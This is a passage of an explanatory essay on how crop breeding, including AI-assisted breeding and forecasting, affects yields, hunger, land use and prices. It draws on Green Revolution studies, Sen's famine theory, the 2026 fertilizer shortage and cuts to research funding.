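Scoring plants from phone pictures could let breeders test varieties on hundreds of ordinary farms instead of a few research stations. CGIAR's Artemis project is developing a system for this. It could be valuable because, as the Odisha results show, earlier trials had overstated the benefit of flood tolerance. Koo also describes breeders recording conversations with farmers in local languages and using language models to find out what the farmers want. That might reveal a problem with taste before a variety is released. Koo gives no results for either method.

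AI can also help match varieties to places. Van Etten, de Sousa and colleagues (2019) gave each farmer three randomly chosen varieties to grow and rank, using over 12,000 plots in Nicaragua, Ethiopia and India. They then used a statistical model to estimate which varieties did best in which weather. The model's predictions remained accurate in new seasons, and its recommendations differed from the existing ones. The study did not show that farmers who follow the advice harvest more, and they can follow it only if someone nearby sells the recommended seed.

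Some advice can help farmers even if they don't change their seed. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach (2019) combined trials of farming advice sent by mobile phone and found an average yield gain of about 4%, which is small, but the messages are very cheap to send. They didn't use AI, so chatbots that answer a farmer's own questions might do better or worse. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) gave farmers in 250 Indian villages a forecast of when the monsoon would start. Farmers planted less land if the forecast was later than they had expected, and those who got good news spent more on inputs. AI weather models now make such forecasts cheaper, and in 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers. Forecasts could be especially useful for deciding when to sow.

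Risk and credit are partly information problems, so AI can ease them too. In Mozambique and Tanzania, a model based on satellite images and rainfall estimated each area's yields and triggered insurance payouts. If over 30% of insured farmers complained that the model had missed a loss, the insurer checked the harvest in the field with imaging software, but farmers were reluctant to complain. Better models would miss fewer losses, but somebody would still have to pay for the insurance.

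Software can do much less about distance and price. A chatbot can tell one of Suri's high-return farmers which hybrid to plant, but she still needs a road to a shop that has it in stock, and money for fertilizer and irrigation. Stopping the sale of bad seed requires inspectors who test what is on sale and can punish the sellers.

Other changes depend mostly on decisions by seed producers. A rust epidemic devastated a third of Ethiopia's wheat area in 2010–11, and producers then stopped multiplying Kubsa, a susceptible variety. Kubsa still covered 33% of the improved wheat area in 2015, but by 2019 it had disappeared from the samples. Over the same four years, the average age of Ethiopian wheat varieties fell from 21 years to 12.5. The change was much easier because resistant replacements were already available. Bobicho, a 2002 variety with some susceptibility to rust, still covered 28% of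 the area in 2019, and Jaleta and colleagues suggest that producers may need to withdraw it too.

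## Whether larger supplies reach people who lack them

When farmers adopt better seed, their harvests rise, but the extra grain may go to people who already eat well, be fed to cattle or be made into fuel. The Green Revolution, the best-studied precedent, made much of the developing world better fed and probably richer, but its gains reached Africa decades later. Hunger today depends more on war, income and the cost of moving food than on the size of the world's harvest.

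### What the Green Revolution changed

Evenson and Gollin (2001), in *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century*, collected records of over 8,000 varieties of 11 food crops released in developing countries between 1965 and 1998. For each crop, they multiplied the share of land planted with new varieties by the extra yield those varieties gave. They then used the results in a model of world food markets, which they ran with and without the breeding gains in developing countries.

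Without those gains, food crops would have cost 35% to 66% more in 1999, and 32 to 42 million more young children would have been malnourished. In South Asia, the share of malnourished children would have been 12 to 15 percentage points higher. Farmers in rich countries would have limited the price increases by growing and exporting more.

This is a simulation, so its results depend on assumptions about how farmers and traders behave. IATP, an American campaign group, denies that the Green Revolution was a primary cause of falling hunger. It objects that the claim rests on the difficulty of imagining how else the world could have grown so much food.

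*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) answers that complaint better because it compares crops and countries that benefited from new varieties at different times. International research centres released the first high-yielding wheat in 1965, for example, but the first high-yielding sorghum only in 1983. Across 90 developing countries, a crop's yield relative to other crops was 9% higher ten years after its first release and 75% higher after 40 years. Before the release, its yield had followed the same trend as those of other crops.

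They then used what each country grew in the early 1960s to predict how much it would gain from new crop varieties. Suppose the new varieties raise rice yields by 60% and millet yields by 10%. A country whose harvest is 80% rice and 20% millet gains 50%, while one with the opposite mix gains 20%. If the two countries' incomes had been growing at similar rates and the first country's then grows faster, the new varieties are a likely cause.

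By this method, the new varieties had raised food crop yields by 44% in the average country by 2010. Had the Green Revolution started ten years later, income per head in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010, and the cumulative loss of income would have been about $83 trillion, roughly a year of world output. Income rose more than food production partly because workers left farms for better-paid jobs.

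The effect on income is less certain than the effect on yields, which is well supported. Gollin and colleagues leave out environmental damage and effects through world prices. Moscona (2019), using a similar approach, found no gain in national income and a decline in manufacturing as farming grew.

New crop varieties lowered infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, according to *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020). The study used mothers' reports of about 600,000 rural births in 37 countries between 1961 and 2000. It compared places within the same country that grew different crops, and so received new varieties at different times. Infant mortality in the sample fell from 18% to 8% over the period, so new varieties could account for between a quarter and half of the fall. The effect was larger in poorer households.

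The researchers had no village records of who planted what, so they estimated local adoption from crop maps and national figures. Better clinics might also have reached the wheat and rice areas first, but the result held when the researchers accounted for access to health care. In *The influence of improved wheat and maize varieties on infant mortality*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found fewer infant deaths in the parts of rural China best suited to the new varieties. Their estimate of about 0.14 percentage points was much smaller, but it measures only the difference between more and less suitable areas.

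### Who gained late or lost out

Much of the delay in Africa came from the order in which breeders improved crops. Breeders in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so the international centres could start from good material. The centres had much less to start from for the crops that many Africans depend on.

| Crop | First high-yielding variety from an international centre |
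| --- | --- |
| Wheat | 1965 |
| Rice, maize | 1966 |
| Cowpea | 1974 |
| Millet | 1982 |
| Sorghum | 1983 |
| Cassava | 1984 |
| Yam | 1990 |

In the 1960s and 1970s, breeders tried to save time by sending Asian and Latin American varieties to Africa, where most of them grew poorly. Evenson and Gollin estimate that breeding added about 1% a year to Asian harvests in the 1970s and 1980s, and a quarter as much in sub-Saharan Africa. Varieties bred for African conditions arrived mainly from the 1980s onwards.

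Farmers whose harvests don't grow could end up worse off than before. Suppose grain falls from $200 to $150 a tonne because harvests have risen elsewhere. A farmer whose harvest grows from two tonnes to three earns $450 instead of $400, while a neighbour still harvesting two tonnes earns $300. Evenson and Gollin's *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* (2003) concludes that farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than prices did. Mantell, reporting on that paper, notes that some farmers lost income. Families who bought their food gained from the lower prices.

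The new varieties did best with plenty of water and fertilizer, and north-western India is still depleting its groundwater. *Solving groundwater depletion in India while achieving food security* describes how the government guaranteed prices for selected crops, bought them mainly from a few states and subsidised electricity for pumping. These policies encouraged farmers to grow thirsty crops and gave them little reason to save water. Better seed made this system profitable, but free power and guaranteed prices kept it going. *Emerging Issues and Potential Opportunities in the Rice–Wheat Cropping System* reports that Punjab's water table fell by about nine metres between 2000 and 2019, and that groundwater is overused in 80% of the areas that officials monitor there.

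Modern varieties also displaced traditional ones, which breeders may need as a source of useful genes. *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement* reports that the area under traditional varieties fell by 88% in Asia, from 156 to 19 million hectares, but by only 9% in Africa. High-yielding wheat and rice also tend to contain less of some vitamins and minerals than traditional types, as *Hidden Hunger in the Age of Abundance* describes. A family can get enough calories from them and still lack iron or zinc. Breeders who use genomic prediction could select for both yield and minerals, but only if they measure the minerals in the plants used to train the model.

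### Whether more food just means more people

In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that larger harvests help only for a while, because better-fed people have more surviving children and the population grows until food per person falls back to where it started.

The Danish economist Ester Boserup reversed the argument in 1965. When land is plentiful, farmers can leave a field unused for years to recover its fertility. As the population grows, they shorten this fallow period, then weed, manure and irrigate, and eventually take several crops a year from the same land. On this view, more people lead to more food, though farmers usually have to work harder. Boserup's theory explains why farmers farm more intensively when they have the means, but they may not find a method in time.

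The Green Revolution is a fair test of Malthus's theory that more food leads to more people, because it raised harvests quickly. Gollin and colleagues found that it slowed population growth. They estimate that the developing world's population grew by 1.9% a year between 1964 and 2010 but would have grown by 2.3% without it, and that a ten-year delay would have added 223 million people by 2010. More infants survived, but parents had fewer children, and children spent longer in school. Countries that grew mostly wheat, rice and maize had faster population growth before 1965, which could have distorted the comparison, but correcting for this made the estimated effect slightly stronger.

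So Malthus was wrong about how families in these countries would respond, but modern families have contraception and schools that families in 1798 lacked. Resources may still have limits, since some of the extra harvest came from groundwater that rain is not replacing.

The best-known argument about resource limits ended in a bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon. In 1968 Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Simon replied that human ingenuity makes resources more plentiful over time, and in 1980 he invited Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they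 cost less.

The world's population grew by over 800 million between 1980 and 1990, yet the metals in their bet lost more than half their real value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was lucky with the dates, because prices were high in 1980, a recession followed, and a cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) tested the same bet for every decade from 1900 onwards and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

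Later prices don't settle the matter either. Metals became much more expensive in the 2000s as China industrialised, although world population was growing more slowly than in the 1980s. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the food price index of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reached its highest level since it began in 1990. A price shows how hard it is to supply what buyers want at the moment, but little about how much is left in the ground. It leaves out anything that nobody pays for, such as groundwater in Punjab, and it can't show whether poor people can afford to buy.

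### Hunger in a world with enough grain

About 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, were hungry in 2025, according to WFP's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026), which presents the UN's annual hunger report. That is 43 million fewer than in 2022. Officials estimate the number from each country's food supply and how unevenly people share it, so the figure is uncertain. Nutrition Insight's *Global hunger eases but healthy diet costs stall women’s and children’s nutrition* (2026) gives a range of 608 to 696 million.

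Africa now has more hungry people than Asia, 309 million compared with 292 million, and one in five Africans is hungry. Many more people get enough calories but eat poorly. Around 2.69 billion people, including two-thirds of Africans, could not afford a healthy diet in 2025.

Getting grain to hungry people every year is harder than growing enough of it, because the amount they lack is small compared with the harvest. If each of the 645 million hungry people needs another 300 kilocalories a day, together they need about 21 million tonnes of grain a year, at about 3,400 kilocalories a kilogram. That is less than 1% of the world's annual cereal harvest of around three billion tonnes.

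Whether people can get the food they need depends heavily on their income. Between 2021 and 2025, the cost of a healthy diet rose by 24%, from $3.44 to $4.28 a day, adjusted for differences in price between countries. Yet the number of people who couldn't afford one fell by about 280 million, so many people's incomes must have risen faster than the cost of food.

Cheaper crops also lower shop prices, but by a smaller percentage, because on average 70% to 75% of what consumers pay covers costs after the farm gate, such as processing, transport and retail. If better seed cut farm prices by 20% and sellers passed on the whole saving, shoppers would pay 5% to 6% less. The saving is larger for families who buy plain grain at a village market, and these are often the poorest. But starchy staples make up little of the cost of a healthy diet. Vegetables, fruit, meat and milk cost much more, and Food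 Security Portal's *Hunger not inevitable, FAO says as global hunger report shows progress* (2026) cites weak refrigeration, unreliable power and poor roads and markets as reasons. A better refrigerant or a cheaper battery could therefore improve some diets more than a better maize hybrid would.

The most severe hunger mostly comes from war. NE Herald's *Pakistan among world's top 10 hunger hotspots as acute food crisis deepens* quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres calling conflict the "primary driver" of acute food insecurity and noting that famine had emerged in two conflict areas, Gaza and Sudan, in the same year. Cyprus Mail's *War drought aid shortfall to fuel hunger in 2026* (2026) reports that failed rains are also worsening hunger in Somalia and Kenya, and that Nigeria could have 4.1 million more people in acute hunger in 2026.

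### Famine without a shortage

*Poverty and Famines* (1981), by the Indian economist Amartya Sen, is the classic account of how people can starve while there is food nearby. Sen argued that whether people starve depends on their "entitlement", meaning all the food they can legally obtain by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from the state. A famine begins when many people's entitlements collapse, even if the harvest is normal.

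A labourer who earns one rupee a day can buy four kilograms of rice at a quarter of a rupee a kilogram. If the price of rice quadruples and wages rise by half, a day's wage buys only 1.5 kilograms. The labourer's family may then starve even if the shops hold as much rice as before.

Sen thought something like this happened in Bengal in 1943, when up to three million people died. By his figures, the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice. Many workers in Calcutta received subsidised food, while rural labourers and fishermen had to pay the higher price from wages that had hardly risen. In Bangladesh in 1974, famine struck in a year when food per head was higher than in the years just before and after. Floods had put farm labourers out of work, and speculation drove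 up prices.

Bowbrick (1986) argued that Sen had badly underestimated the shortage in Bengal, and Tauger (2003) argued that a fungal disease had destroyed far more rice there than the official statistics recorded. Harvests certainly collapsed in some other famines, and Sen never denied that a bad harvest can cause one. In China, grain output fell by nearly 30% between 1958 and 1960, though the government made the famine worse by taking too much of the remaining grain.

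Sen's theory also fits sieges poorly. He was describing people who can't obtain food by lawful means, while a family in a besieged city may have money and still find nothing to buy because soldiers have stopped the lorries. Better crops can't do much about that. They can help in the famines Sen described, by holding down the price of rice or providing work at harvest. Drought- or flood-tolerant varieties may be particularly useful in these famines, because labourers lose work in the same season that food becomes expensive.

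### Feed, fuel and waste

People eat only part of what farmers grow. In *Redefining agricultural yields*, Cassidy and colleagues (2013) traced the calories in the world's crops around 2000. People ate 55% of them directly, animals ate 36%, and 9% went to biofuel and other industrial uses. Only about 12% of the calories in feed became meat, milk and eggs. So for every 100 calories grown, people got about 59, and using all crops directly as food would have raised the calories available to people by about 70%.

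The FAO estimates that about 13% of food is lost between harvest and the shop. The UN Environment Programme estimates that households, restaurants and shops threw away 19% of the food that reached them in 2022. After both losses, about 70% of the food people might have eaten is left.

An article in Scientific American (2011) proposed eating less meat and wasting less food alongside raising yields on the least productive farms. These changes could free a great deal of food, but it wouldn't automatically go to hungry people. If Europeans ate half as much pork, for example, grain would become cheaper and farmers would sow less of it. Poor buyers would gain something from the lower price, but they wouldn't get all the grain no longer fed to pigs. The total also doesn't reflect differences in quality, since animal products supply protein and minerals that many poor diets lack.

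How much AI crop breeding helps hungry people depends partly on how the crops are used, and much commercial breeding goes into maize and soybeans. Most soybean meal feeds animals, and about a third of American maize goes to ethanol plants, which return part of it as feed. A better American maize hybrid therefore helps hungry people mostly by lowering the world price of grain. Better cassava or cowpea varieties help the families that grow them much more directly.

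### When higher yields use more land

A farmer who harvests more from each hectare needs less land to grow the same amount. But higher yields also make farming more profitable, so the farmer may clear more land. Economists call this second effect rebound. When it is strong enough to increase total use of the resource, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

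Baldos, Cisneros-Pineda and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses, terrestrial carbon emissions*, modelled world farming from 1961 to 2015 with and without improved varieties in developing countries, using a grid of squares about 27 kilometres wide. They found that farmers tended to expand their cropland where they adopted the new varieties, while lower prices discouraged farmers elsewhere from clearing land. The second effect was larger, so the varieties reduced the world's cropland by about 16 million hectares overall.

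The land saved by the new seed equals only about 1% of the world's cropland. An earlier study had put the saving at 18 to 27 million hectares. Even so, Baldos and colleagues estimate that sparing the land kept about 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air and saved around 1,000 threatened species, though the species figure is very uncertain. Parts of sub-Saharan Africa and Vietnam lost species because the new seed made it worthwhile to clear land there. A country that wants higher yields and also wants to keep its forests may have to protect the forests separately.

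In the same model, the new varieties lower world crop prices by 1.7%, far less than Evenson and Gollin estimated. The two studies cover different periods and crops, but the estimates probably differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how readily other farmers would have made up the shortfall without the new varieties. If Baldos and colleagues are closer to the truth, consumers gained little from lower prices, and most of the benefit went to the places that grew the new varieties. That would make it more important to breed crops that poor farmers grow themselves.

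Materials can rebound too. Suppose a new design halves the amount of metal in a product and also halves the product's price. Total use of the metal then changes by a factor of

2^(η − 1)

where η, the elasticity of demand, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If η is 0.3, the use of metal falls by 38%. If η is 1.5, it rises by 41%. Magee and Devezas (2017) examined 57 materials and technologies and found none in which technical improvement alone had reduced total use. In the few cases where the use of a material had fallen, such as asbestos, the usual reasons were safety rules or a substitute. Their sample covers decades in which the world economy was growing quickly, and demand for some goods may eventually level off.

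For people who have too little, rebound is a benefit. Fouquet and Pearson (2006) estimated that artificial light in Britain cost about 3,000 times less in 2000 than in 1800, and that each person used several thousand times more of it. Solar panels are now having a similar effect in Pakistan, which imported about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024, according to the research group Ember. Households and firms bought most of them to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. This required no invention in Pakistan because the panels had become so cheap. But farmers there also use solar panels to pump groundwater, and once they own the panels, pumping costs them almost nothing. They may deplete their groundwater, as farmers in Indian Punjab did.

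### The fertilizer shortage of 2026

Good seed can't replace missing nitrogen, and the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, has made nitrogen fertilizer scarcer and more expensive. About a third of the fertilizer that travels by sea used to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, according to NPR's *How a fertilizer shortage caused by the Iran war could affect U.S* (2026). The closure of the strait reduced those shipments and also the Gulf's exports of natural gas, which factories elsewhere use to make the hydrogen for ammonia. The World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* reports that the price of urea, the most common nitrogen fertilizer, reached its highest level since 2022. *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the region's fertilizer exports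 had fallen by 70% by the end of October.

Suppose a wheat farmer who harvests four tonnes a hectare cuts nitrogen by 30 kilograms a hectare, and each kilogram would have produced 20 kilograms of grain. The farmer loses 600 kilograms a hectare, or 15% of the harvest. Breeding that adds 1% a year would take about 14 years to make up this loss. Breeders can reduce it with varieties that use nitrogen better, and farmers can plant more beans, whose roots host bacteria that capture nitrogen from the air. Both take time, and crops would still need nitrogen.

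The world has not run out of food so far, and FAO expects the second-largest cereal harvest on record in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026). Some farmers had probably bought their fertilizer before the war, and soil keeps part of the nutrients from earlier years, so the worst effects may come in 2027. Forecasters also expect a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that often brings drought to parts of Asia and southern Africa. IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026) described a mixed picture for prices and supplies in September.

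The shortage won't affect everyone equally. NPR expects little change in American grocery prices, since crops are a small part of what shoppers there pay for. A farmer in Malawi or Nepal may go without fertilizer because richer farmers can pay more for what remains. Sen's argument about food applies to fertilizer as well. Before the war, the UN's hunger report projected 503 million hungry people in 2030. It now projects 510 to 520 million, not counting the effects of El Niño. IFDC, a non-profit fertilizer research centre, argues in its *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #26* (2026) that further fertilizer crises are inevitable and that whether they turn into food crises depends on investment now.

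### Who pays for the research

Public money and charities paid for nearly all of the Green Revolution. Private firms produced under 5% of the new varieties in Evenson and Gollin's records, and those were all hybrid maize, sorghum or millet, whose seed farmers have to keep buying. The international centres let any country use their varieties, and farmers passed the seed on to their neighbours. The centres employed a few percent of the scientists breeding maize and wheat for poor countries, but 36% of the new varieties of all crops came directly from crosses made at the centres.

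Companies do most of the breeding of maize and soybeans in rich countries. Their work also helps some poorer farmers, but they concentrate on the pests and climates of places where customers can pay. Moscona and Sastry found in *Inappropriate Technology* that varieties developed against the pests of rich countries spread much less in places with different pests. AI could help by making it cheaper to breed for small markets. But a model needs data from thousands of tested plants, and companies have gathered far more records on maize than anyone has on yams or teff.

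Governments would have to pay for most of the missing records, and many are cutting back. According to the Department of Agriculture, US public spending on farm research fell by about a third between 2002 and 2019, after inflation. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the aid agency USAID and ended funding for most of its Feed the Future Innovation Labs, in which American universities worked on crops such as sorghum, millet and soybeans with partners in poor countries. USAID had provided about 40% of the income of CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre. Britain is cutting its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. The cuts also affect people who are hungry now. Action Against Hunger told Nutrition Insight in 2026 that it had lost over 60% of its staff and scaled back more than 40% of its nutrition sites.

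Farm research costs little compared with its possible benefits. The international centres together spend something under $1 billion a year, so the $83 trillion benefit that Gollin and colleagues estimate would fund them at that rate for over 80,000 years. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the research was worth far more than it cost. Future returns may be lower, since farming is a smaller part of most economies than it was in 1965. The benefits of farm research take decades to build up, so few people will notice the effect of this year's cuts until it is too late to reverse it quickly.

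Access to the results matters as much as funding, and it depends partly on how patent holders license them. Syngenta and other patent holders let farmers in developing countries grow Golden Rice without a fee if they earn less than $10,000 a year from farming. The Broad Institute and Corteva, which control many of the patents on CRISPR in crops, let universities and non-profit organisations use it for research without charge. But a small seed company that wants to sell an edited variety still needs a licence, and may not be able to afford the lawyers.

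Anyone can download models such as PlantCAD2 for plants or MatterGen for materials, but the field records needed to predict yield, such as those from Corteva's maize trials, are much harder to get. During the Green Revolution, a breeder in Kenya could write to Mexico for a packet of seed and start crossing. Today, a breeder who wants to use genomic prediction on cassava also needs other people's trial results.
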